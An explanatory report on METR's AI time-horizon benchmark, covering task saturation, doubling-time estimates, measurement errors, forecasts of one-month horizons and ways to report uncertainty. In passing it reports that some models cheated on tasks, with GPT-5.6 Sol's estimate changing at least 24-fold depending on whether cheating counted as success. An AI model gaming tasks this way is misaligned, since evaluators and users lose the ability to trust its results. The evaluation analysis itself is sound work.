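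The report by Kinniment and colleagues has a section of robustness checks and separate appendices on estimating difficulty and timing people, on diagnostics for the time horizons, and on a modelling method that METR calls MCI. Diagnostics are particularly important after such a large extension. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. The essential check is whether AI models succeed less often as the new tasks get longer.

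The open-ended tasks complicate this check. If the longest tasks are also the vaguest, an AI model may fail them because the goal is unclear, and those failures will look like an effect of length in the fitted curve. Its estimated horizon would then be shorter than if the tasks were clearly specified and took people just as long. METR could separate the two effects by including both vague and clearly specified tasks at every length, though this would require many more tasks.

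Changing the task suite also makes it harder to compare new AI models with older ones. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on TH1.0. METR said that some of the others were no longer available, some needed large changes to the software that gives them tools, and some had been too far behind the leading AI models to affect the trend. Each new suite can therefore leave some older models with estimates only from an earlier suite.

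Adding longer tasks will not solve the problem for long if progress continues at the present rate. Making the longest tasks ten times longer leaves room for 3.3 more doublings of the time horizon, which would take about a year at the doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November report.

### Work that a program cannot score

Some of the new tests avoid the ceiling in another way, by asking for work whose quality people have to judge. According to Newsroom America, METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design test, whereas a year earlier the verdict was "clearly below the bar". METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a design evidently doesn't have to be useful in practice to meet the bar.

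These verdicts show improvement, but they can't extend the time-horizon chart because a borderline pass doesn't correspond to a number of hours. Two verdicts a year apart also can't show how fast performance is rising. Matt Putz of METR, who contributed to the November report, expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain hard to establish. Two likely reasons are that expert raters are scarce and that they disagree about what counts as good work.

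Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's use of more creative tests and was not surprised that AI models fell short on them, but said the subject needs much more work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason to expect weak results on such tests. Benchmark makers who need tasks that a program can score tend to choose clear-cut work and leave out the messiness of real projects. Naam credits METR with understanding this gap between benchmarks and real projects and working to reduce it.

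### Ways to report a saturated result

Reporting a lower bound requires the fewest claims about what the suite could not measure. The bound should have a stated confidence level, because "at least 16 hours" and a 95% bound of about nine and a half hours are different claims. The main drawback is that several strong AI models released in succession may all have the same bound, in which case a chart of the bounds would show a plateau even if the models' abilities were rising quickly.

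A range keeps more of the information. For Mythos Preview, a range of 8.5 to 55 hours shows readers that an apparent lead of a few hours means little. For GPT-5.6 Sol, separate results under each scoring rule are more useful, because readers couldn't tell from a single range of 11.3 to over 270 hours why it is so wide. However, people may quote whichever figure suits them, and a reader who sees only "270 hours" can't tell that it depends on counting cheating as success.

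METR can also choose not to publish a number. Its policy is to release a time horizon once an AI model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. In 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. Withholding a number avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from its absence that the suite was too easy, because METR also skips models when its staff have limited time. Others may publish projections from different benchmarks instead, and the errors in those are harder to judge. METR could remove much of this ambiguity by briefly stating why a figure is missing.

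The remaining option is to use a different scale. The simplest is the 80% horizon, which needs no new tasks and stays fairly precise for a while after the 50% horizon has become unstable. But it measures how reliably a model completes tasks as well as how long a task it can complete, so it can't simply continue the 50% chart.

METR has tried a measure in dollars called the expenditure horizon. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it is the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI model is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. Because the measure records the size of the improvement, an AI model can't reach the top of the scale just by passing every task.

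METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from a highly optimised version of the program, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of human work.

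Even the best results were small speedups, about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% from GPT-5.5. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The scale therefore still had plenty of room to measure larger gains when The Decoder described it, but METR stresses that the human costs are uncertain. If people needed $5,000 for each 1% speedup, the AI models would remain cheaper than people up to a larger budget. The results also come from a single project, so they cover less variety than a suite of 228 tasks.

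AI companies can also use their own work to measure models. At OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, so those tasks are far from saturated. OpenAI also asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. Neither measure is capped by a longest task, but the completion rate changes with the work that researchers delegate, and the survey results depend on their opinions.

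## Do these errors change the estimated rate of progress?

Most of the errors described so far change the estimated rate of progress much less than they change any single time horizon. METR's estimates of the doubling time (how long the longest horizon takes to double) range from about three months to more than six, but most of that range comes from which years each estimate covers, not from errors in the horizons.

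### From horizons to a doubling time

METR takes the AI models that had the longest horizon when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × d

with these symbols:

- h is the AI model's 50% time horizon.
- d is its release date, in years.
- a sets the height of the line.
- b is the slope of the line, the number of doublings per year.

The doubling time is 1/b years. For its confidence interval, Kwa and colleagues recalculated the horizons and the line for 10,000 bootstrap resamples.

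An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds the same amount to every logarithm, so the line moves up or down but its slope, b, stays the same. An error that grows with task length changes the slope. In this invented example, an evaluator publishes horizons for four AI models released a year apart. The last two columns show what the true horizons would be under two kinds of error.

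| Release | Published horizon | If all human times are twice too long | If the overestimate grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Year 2 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Year 3 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Year 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 7.6 months |

If all human times are recorded as twice their true length, AI models reach any given horizon six months later than the published line indicates. A twofold error always shifts a forecast date by one doubling time, and a tenfold error shifts it by 3.3 doubling times. If the overestimate grows with task length, the published horizon gets further from the correct one each year. It is 2.4 times the correct value in year 4 and would be 5.6 times the correct value in year 7.

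An error of this kind probably affected Kwa and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for AI models from 2024. The benchmark's time estimates fall furthest below the contractors' times on the easiest repairs. This shortens the estimated horizons of weak AI models most, which makes growth look faster.

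### METR's estimates

The table gives the doubling times that METR published with TH1.1 and the more recent figure from Kinniment and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

| Task suite | AI models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1, with TH1.0 estimates before 2023 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | — | 3.6-fold |
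| TH1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9-fold |
| TH1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | — | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | — | 17-fold |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | up to autumn 2026 | about 110 days (3.6 months) | — | 10-fold |

Changing the task suite from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shortened the more recent doubling times by about a fifth. Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 shortened the doubling time by almost half on TH1.0 and by more than half on TH1.1.

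The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 hardly affected the slope. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the corrected doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158 days.

### What moved the slope

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell because TH1.1 lowered the horizons of the early GPT-4 versions and raised those of recent AI models. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, the horizon grew 26-fold on TH1.0 and 61-fold on TH1.1. These two models alone would give a doubling time of 187 days on TH1.0 and 148 days on TH1.1. The full trend lines for the two suites are also fitted to partly different sets of AI models.

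The two suites give the same doubling time for the whole series, but this agreement is weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trend lines use the same three early points. By a rough calculation, these points account for about two-thirds of the spread in release dates (measured by squared distance from the average date), so they strongly affect the slope. METR also notes that the combined series looks slightly less straight.

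### Choosing a start date

A later start date makes sense if progress really sped up around 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above their long-run trend line (p = 0.006). Outside METR's tasks, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

A trend fitted over a shorter period has a less certain slope. Suppose seven AI models come out at three-month intervals, and their horizons scatter around the true trend line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The standard error of the slope is then 0.38 doublings per year, so a true doubling time of 104 days could easily be estimated as anything from 86 to 132 days. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rested on only seven leading AI models.

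Choosing the start date after seeing the data biases the estimated rate of progress. If an analyst starts the fit where the chart turns upwards, some of the apparent acceleration will be due to chance. The estimate depends just as much on the last data point. Lee noted in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. He concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artifact, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

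Fitting the line only to AI models that set records can also make it steeper. A model is more likely to set a record if its time horizon is overestimated by chance, so the records are somewhat too high on average, especially when the errors are large. The errors have grown as models approached the limit of what the task suite can measure, so this bias probably raises the recent end of the line more than the early end.

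### Did the trend change significantly between suites?

The TH1.1 doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the TH1.0 interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is a weak test, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. A shift of a given size is therefore more surprising than it would be if all the tasks were new.

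By a rough calculation, the two intervals imply standard errors of about 13% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, and the doubling times differ by 23%. If the suites were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 16%, and the shift would be only 1.4 standard errors. The correlation between the suites is perhaps 0.5 if only the unchanged tasks count as shared, and 0.8 if the revised ones count too. With those correlations, the shift is two to three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

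This supports METR's view that the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The calculation assumes that every task affects the slope equally and ignores differences in which AI models were included, so it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the tasks.

### Long tasks without measured times

Kwa argued for METR that errors in human times hardly affect the long-run doubling time, and a rough calculation supports this. The horizons from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 span about 13.2 doublings. If the longest horizon estimate were double its true value and the shortest were correct, the true growth would be 12.2 doublings. The doubling time would then rise by only 8%, from 196 days to about 212.

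The same error has a far larger effect on a growth rate measured over a single year, which is why Cunningham's warning about long tasks without baselines concerns the acceleration of 2025. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The table shows how the doubling time between these two models changes if estimated human times have put the later horizon off by a factor of two.

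| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time during 2025 |
|---|---|
| 160 minutes (published figure twice too long) | 193 days |
| 320 minutes (published figure correct) | 113 days |
| 640 minutes (published figure twice too short) | 80 days |

In the first case, the acceleration disappears and progress in 2025 matches the long-run trend. A factor of two is only an illustration, and many of the tasks that determine this horizon have measured times. But METR can't rule out the error by adding more AI models to the chart, because all the models would attempt the same tasks.

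ErnestScribbler tested several errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even where the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. If they did, the listed times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

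### Is the trend a straight line at all?

A constant doubling time is itself an assumption. Moss tested it by fitting the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of the AI models and the path of ability over time together, instead of first calculating horizons and then drawing a line. The data came from TH1.1 and ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Moss compared four paths:

- a straight line, which means a constant doubling time
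- a quadratic curve, which bends upwards
- a power law, which could have bent either way but turned out to bend upwards
- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four curves fit the results almost equally well. Their average squared errors were all 0.067 to three decimal places. On a stricter test, predicting results left out of the fit, they also performed about equally well. But their forecasts differed greatly. The saturating curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three must eventually reach any horizon.

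Kwa objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these paths would fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. Moss then added the older results, and the four paths still fitted about equally well. The longer series has a visible bend that a single smooth curve fits poorly. Moss thought a line with a break around the release of o1 would look better, but did not fit one.

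A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few years of data can't settle the question. The first doubling takes 110 days in all three cases. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in the first case, the same time in the second, and 10% more in the third.

| Time for each doubling | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 298 days | 2.0 years |
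| Stays the same | 330 days | 3.0 years |
| Grows by 10% | 364 days | 4.8 years |

After three doublings, the accelerating path is about a month ahead of the steady one. At this rate the horizon grows by 22% in a month, much less than the error in a single estimate. After ten doublings, the gap between them is a year, and the gap between the fastest and slowest paths is almost three years.

### Is the slope more reliable than the horizons?

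METR argues that the rate of progress is more certain than any single horizon, because errors shared across AI models largely cancel in the slope. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way. Single horizons were uncertain by about a factor of two. The doubling time of the 80% horizons was almost the same, at 204 days, and the trends were similar for messier and less messy tasks.

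Kwa adds that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. With the three early points weighted as above, that sixfold difference would change the doubling time by only about a tenth.

This case is strong for the long-run trend but weaker for comparisons between distant points, because different tasks determine each point's horizon. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks of a few seconds and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours, so an unlucky choice of long tasks affects only the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run slope is reliable mainly because the points are so many years and doublings apart. A trend line that starts in 2024 has less of this advantage.

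Gregory Lewis raised a different objection in August 2026, about the chart's vertical axis. The errors may not change the slope of log horizon, but analysts could measure progress on many other scales. The same results can curve sharply upward in hours, form a straight line in log hours, and flatten in per cent of tasks solved once AI models approach 100%.

The choice of scale matters because Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Measured in carefully converted minutes, the leading AI models would have moved quickly through this stretch in 2024 and slowed down afterwards, while measured by ability they would have improved more evenly. METR's published horizons follow ability closely, so the easy stretch probably didn't cause the acceleration on METR's chart. But it does make the doubling time in minutes a poor measure of how hard each doubling was.

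The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Kwa accepts that an AI system able to do any task a person can do would have an infinite horizon. If a system can reach that point with finite ability, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, even if ability rises steadily. An upward bend in log horizon would then partly reflect the choice of scale.

METR's case and the objection can both be right. The slope is a fairly robust summary of how horizons on this kind of task have grown, but robustness to measurement error doesn't make log horizon the natural scale for extrapolating in a straight line.

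The estimated rate of progress can also depend on the success level chosen. The success rates discussed earlier for OpenAI's agents on the company's own work imply that their 50% horizon doubles in about five months, but that their 80% horizon, the level Naam uses, takes nearly two years to double. Both estimates are based on only two months of data.

### A second evaluator

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, first estimated a doubling time of about 8 months for cybersecurity tasks and later revised it to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first figure implies 8-fold growth and the second 34-fold.

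The two organizations' time horizons aren't comparable, because their tasks, human completion times and testing software differ, and an hour of work for a security specialist may not be as hard for an AI model as an hour of general programming. Doubling times are easier to compare, because any constant factor between the two scales cancels out, but they must cover the same period and use the same success level.

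In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that METR's recent trend comes from a few peculiar tasks. It doesn't show that AI has improved as quickly at other kinds of work, because both evaluators test many of the same models on work that a program can score, and METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

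### From the trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to forecast when AI models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They calculated the interval by varying the tasks, runs, AI models, human times and fitting choices 10,000 times each. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would move to 2027 or even late 2026. They warned that the calculation left out most of their uncertainty, which came from future changes to the trend and from how well the tasks represent real work.

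The table repeats the forecast from a later starting point, Claude Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. The last column assumes the model's true horizon was half as long.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | If the starting horizon is twice too long |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | February 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2027 | January 2028 |
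| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | May 2027 |

The choice of trend shifts the date by 17 months, while a factor-of-two error in the starting horizon shifts it by three to six and a half months. But if the horizon for everyday research is 18 times shorter than on METR's tasks, as the rough comparison with OpenAI's data suggested, and the doubling time is 110 days, AI models would reach one month of such work about 15 months later.

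Forecasters faced this choice of trend in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of that year. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent doubling time might have been shorter. She soon judged that too low. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours, a doubling time of 131 days would have given about 40 hours by the end of the year, and a doubling time of 89 days would have given more than 100. METR's rough figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was a work week, which was already well above her guess.

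Forecasts that reach further ahead depend even more on the shape of the trend. The AI Futures Project, a research group, includes a parameter in its timelines forecast for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

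## How should evaluators report the uncertainty?

An evaluator should give a rounded time horizon and its 95% interval in the same phrase, and list separately how much the estimate changes under other reasonable analyses. METR already publishes most of this information, but much of it is in separate posts, and many people see a time horizon only in a headline or screenshot.

### How people quote the chart

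After METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Natural20 reported "14.5 hours" and added that the confidence interval "stretches up to 98 hours". The passage omits the lower end, 6 hours, so readers don't learn that the horizon may be less than half the estimate. The newsletter also describes the 14.5 hours as labour "replaced in a single AI session", although the AI model fails half the time at tasks of that length.

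Other reports misstate the rate of progress. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, doubles in that time, but success rates change much less. At METR's average slope, an AI model with twice the horizon of an older one succeeds 65% of the time on tasks the older one completes 50% of the time, and 94% of the time on tasks the older one completes 90% of the time.

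Kwa adds in his January 2026 post for METR that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the AI model will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

Some headlines give only the task length. The title of Faisal's article on GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives no success rate, field of work or uncertainty range. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that social media posts about METR's original paper made claims about tasks in general, which the paper had not done. None of the posts Marcus saw mentioned that the result might not extend beyond software.

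The chart also influences powerful people. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's abilities and risks. Nguyen and Fithian think it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, a possibility that METR's chart doesn't measure. These people may have read the chart correctly, but their interest in it makes other people's mistakes more harmful.

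News reports can include an interval. In the MIT Technology Review article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, Huckins (2026) gave the range for Claude Opus 4.5 as two to 20 hours, a sensible rounding of METR's interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The magazine's second article, *The most misunderstood graph in AI just got a major update*, appeared on 20 November 2026. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the article attributed many of the misreadings to the complexity of the chart's measures and said that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's main estimate from that chart was about seven months, and four months fits only the AI models released since 2024. Evaluators should state the period a doubling time covers, just as they should give a confidence interval with a horizon.

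METR's own staff share the concern. Kwa wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, also of METR, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

### What METR publishes, and what the chart leaves out

By August 2026, METR's page of current figures included a chart, 95% intervals, the warning about measurements above 16 hours, a log of updates, the raw data, the analysis code and answers to common misunderstandings. Readers could switch between TH1.0 and TH1.1. Separate research notes covered other curves, errors in human times and the effect of public tasks.

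METR's open data allowed Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, Zhao and ErnestScribbler to reanalyse its results without access to its private tasks. ErnestScribbler reports that AI wrote practically all the code for one of these reanalyses, so such checks may come to take much less work. ErnestScribbler also published that code, so others can look for mistakes in it.

Someone who looks only at the chart still misses several things:

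- The warning applies to measurements above 16 hours. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is below that limit and seems safe, although its interval extends to 66 hours.
- The main chart shows sampling error but no results from other analyses. A reader has to find Barry's note to learn that a different fit gives 8.4 hours.
- The log entry for 3 March 2026 says only that METR corrected a regularization mistake "that affected our measurements". Someone who remembers 14.5 hours can't tell from this line how much the number changed.
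- The page still used 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in its answers to common questions. That figure comes from TH1.0, while the estimate on TH1.1 was 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

METR also shows confidence intervals and task-level results in separate plots. The main chart shows the interval for each horizon. A second plot shows every task as a point, coloured by the AI model's success rate, with the fitted curve drawn through the points.

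### What experiments on readers suggest

Admitting uncertainty reduced people's trust only slightly in five experiments by van der Bles and colleagues (2020), which may reassure evaluators who fear losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports the experiments, which had 5,780 participants in total and included one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a number alone, while others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in their trust in the number and its source occurred mostly when the statement was verbal.

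This is a good reason to print "5 to 66 hours" instead of "highly uncertain". But the experiments used public statistics on subjects such as immigration and global warming, so they don't show how people react to a range whose upper end is thirteen times its lower end. A reader may also trust METR fully and still wrongly think that a 12-hour horizon means an AI model can do every task shorter than 12 hours.

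Error bars can encourage that kind of mistake. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared two kinds of bar. A 95% confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average, while a 95% prediction interval describes the spread of individual outcomes. Compared with people who saw prediction intervals, people who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for a treatment and overestimated its effect. They also underestimated how much individual outcomes varied.

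METR's bars are confidence intervals, so readers are likely to make the same mistake. More tasks would narrow the bars without making any single task more predictable. Plotting individual tasks is the natural remedy, because readers can then see failures on short tasks and successes on long ones. But the experiment involved two groups with different averages, and the effect may not be equally strong on a chart of many AI models over time.

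The Bank of England's experience is a reason to be wary of elaborate charts. For decades it published fan charts, whose shaded bands around a forecast show how likely each range of outcomes is. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's practice in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He found that the charts had weak conceptual foundations and received little public attention. He recommended dropping them and publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast.

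The review's advice on scenarios applies well to time-horizon estimates, since a list of estimates under different analyses serves the same purpose. Its case against the bands is less applicable, because a fan chart describes the future of an economy and relies partly on a committee's judgement, whereas METR's interval comes from a procedure anyone can repeat. The review also drew on interviews and the Bank's forecasting record, and didn't test different charts on readers.

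### Rounding and ranges

Reporting a horizon as "4 hours 49 minutes" suggests more precision than the estimate has. METR could round each horizon to the nearest half doubling, such as 8, 11, 16 or 23 hours. This would change an estimate by at most 19%. If the interval spans a factor of two each way, the rounding error would widen it by only about 4% on the logarithmic scale.

Rounding can make small changes look larger. METR's correction in March lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 17%, from 14.5 hours to 12. On the rounded scale, it would have fallen from 16 hours to 11, or about 30%. Rounding suits headlines and chart labels, but the data file should keep the exact values for anyone who calculates ratios or doubling times.

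Reporting the range first makes the uncertainty harder to miss. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for an AI model that must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The model nearly saturated the tasks, so the post gives its 50% horizon as between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The narrower range shows that values near 8 minutes or 1 hour are less likely than those in the middle.

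METR could do the same from its bootstrap results. If the errors on each side of the estimate follow half a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a 50% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would run from about 9 to 22 hours, compared with 5 to 66 hours for the 95% interval. A chart could show the 50% interval as a thick bar and the 95% interval as a thin line. Nguyen and Fithian draw nested 80% and 95% intervals this way when they compare their curves.

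Evaluators should say what a range represents, because it may not describe an error. Naam reproduces a projection by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful AI models available can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd calculated it from Anthropic's internal capability index. METR's interval for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a reader who mistook Todd's range for a confidence interval would think his projection was more precise than METR's direct measurement.

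A lower bound is shorter than a range and still useful when a suite is saturated. On the same bell-curve assumption, METR could say with 95% confidence that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is at least about 6 hours. That helps readers who want to know what the model can already do. But it leaves out the upper end, which matters more to readers worried about dangerous abilities, because for them the more serious mistake is to underestimate the model.

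### Estimates under other analyses

A table of alternative estimates shows uncertainty that resampling cannot capture, and lets readers see which modeling decisions matter. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding a ceiling on reliability changes the estimated horizon by less than an hour, while using a shared slope changes it by more than three hours.

Choosing which rows to include in the table is difficult. An evaluator could make a result look more certain by listing ten similar curves, or very uncertain by including analyses that fit badly. Readers may also treat every row as equally likely. A short table should therefore include the choices that move the estimate most in either direction, with any evidence for preferring one. For the shared slope, the evaluator would note that it predicted held-out tasks best.

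### Comparisons and diagnostic plots

Many readers of the chart want to know whether a new AI model is better than the last one. They could judge this from a confidence interval on the ratio of the two models' time horizons. If METR drew the same tasks for every AI model in each resample, it could publish a file with one row per resample and one column per model, and anyone could use it to calculate an interval for any ratio. For the 26 AI models in Nguyen and Fithian's data, 10,000 resamples would take 260,000 fits, fewer than the roughly 300,000 that METR's full analysis already needs.

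But 26 AI models form 325 pairs, and someone who searches them all for a clear lead may find one that is due to chance. METR's main page could show only the comparison between each new model and the previous leader and leave the rest in the file.

Diagnostic plots help with a different question, whether the hours mean anything. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for this:

1. The tasks represent the real work of interest.
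2. One number for an AI model's ability and one for a task's difficulty are enough to describe the results.
3. The human time has a clear and consistent meaning, and the evaluator has measured it well.
4. Human time predicts whether AI models succeed.
5. Equal steps in human time mean equal steps in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian's two plots address only the fourth and fifth conditions, and they assume the other three. So a good plot doesn't show whether the tasks resemble ordinary jobs.

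The plots also take more effort to read. Nguyen and Fithian admit that their chart of success rates at fixed task lengths has an unintuitive scale and makes exponential growth harder to see. Evaluators should put diagnostics one click away from the headline result and, when these reveal a problem, describe it in a plain sentence on the main page.

### Versions and rules fixed in advance

Evaluators should label every published horizon with the versions of the task suite and the analysis. "TH1.1" alone doesn't distinguish the 14.5 hours first published for Claude Opus 4.6 from the corrected 12, because both estimates used the same tasks. A label such as "TH1.1, March 2026 fit" would. A log of old and new values would also let readers update numbers they have already quoted. Labels add clutter and can't correct old screenshots, but they show which of two conflicting numbers is current.

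Fixing the rules before the results arrive also protects against unintentional bias. If evaluators examine surprising results more closely than expected ones, they will correct more of the errors that make an AI model look unusual and miss more of those that keep it near the trend line. The chart will then look smoother than it should.

Some of METR's procedures already limit how much its own judgement can affect an estimate. It uses a small development set to choose the software around an AI model and fix spurious failures, then runs the model on a separate, larger set of test tasks. Several people review runs that may involve cheating before METR settles the scores. Its policy of publishing an estimate it can "stand behind" leaves more room for judgement.

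Before seeing a model's results, METR could publish a rule for how it will score cheating, which curve and tasks it will use, and when it will withhold an estimate. Readers would then have known which estimate was the main one for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated time horizon changed at least 24-fold depending on how cheating was scored.

Fixed rules can also preserve mistakes. Any rule written in 2025 would have included the penalty that made METR's curves too shallow. Evaluators therefore need a way to change a rule openly, by explaining why and publishing the results under both the old and new rules.

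### Do wide ranges make the measure useless?

A wide range is still useful when every value in it leads to the same answer. Before testing GPT-6 Astra, the researchers forecast that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then estimated Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to 1 hour. That whole range is above 7 minutes, so AI passed the first mark early. The range also includes values below and above 30 minutes, so it is unclear whether AI has reached the second.

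The lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 40 times the upper end of the interval for GPT-4, so there was clearly progress between them. The interval is also narrow enough to decide whether a manager should give Claude Opus 4.6 week-long software tasks without supervision. The manager should not, because even at the upper end of the interval, a horizon of 66 hours, the model would fail about 39% of 40-hour tasks at METR's average slope.

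People may quote results selectively, as the newsletter did with "98 hours". Leaving out the range wouldn't prevent this, because a point estimate on its own is already a selective account of the evidence. Evaluators can make careless quotation less likely by keeping the estimate and both ends of the range together, as in "12 hours (5 to 66)", and by printing them inside the chart image, since screenshots lose any warning in the surrounding text.

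Witkin objects that flawed research persuades experts when it lends "a sheen of rigor" to a story they already accept. An interval can add to that appearance of rigor if readers think it covers every error, so the caption has to list the main errors the interval leaves out.

METR could test these ideas by showing different versions of the chart to randomly chosen groups and asking them whether one AI model is clearly better than another, or whether a 12-hour horizon means success on all shorter tasks. With about 400 people per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% correct answers. It would cost far less than timing people on a new set of long tasks.

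### Rewriting "12 hours"

A report on Claude Opus 4.6 might have the headline "AI can now work for 12 hours". This version keeps the number and corrects the meaning:

On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at work that takes a skilled newcomer roughly 12 hours. Allowing for the choice of tasks, the range is 5 to 66 hours, and other reasonable analyses give 6 to 18 hours.

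If a headline has no room for a range, it is safer to report the success rate at a fixed task length than a time horizon. For example, "Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of day-long software tasks" holds under both main fits. METR's curve gives 56% success on eight-hour tasks and the shared-slope curve gives 51%, although their horizons differ more, at 12 and 8.4 hours.

The accompanying table separates sampling error from analysis choices.

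| Type of uncertainty | Version of the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | METR's published analysis | 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
| Analysis choice | Reliability ceiling of 99.5% | 11 hours |
| Analysis choice | Same slope for all AI models | 8 hours |
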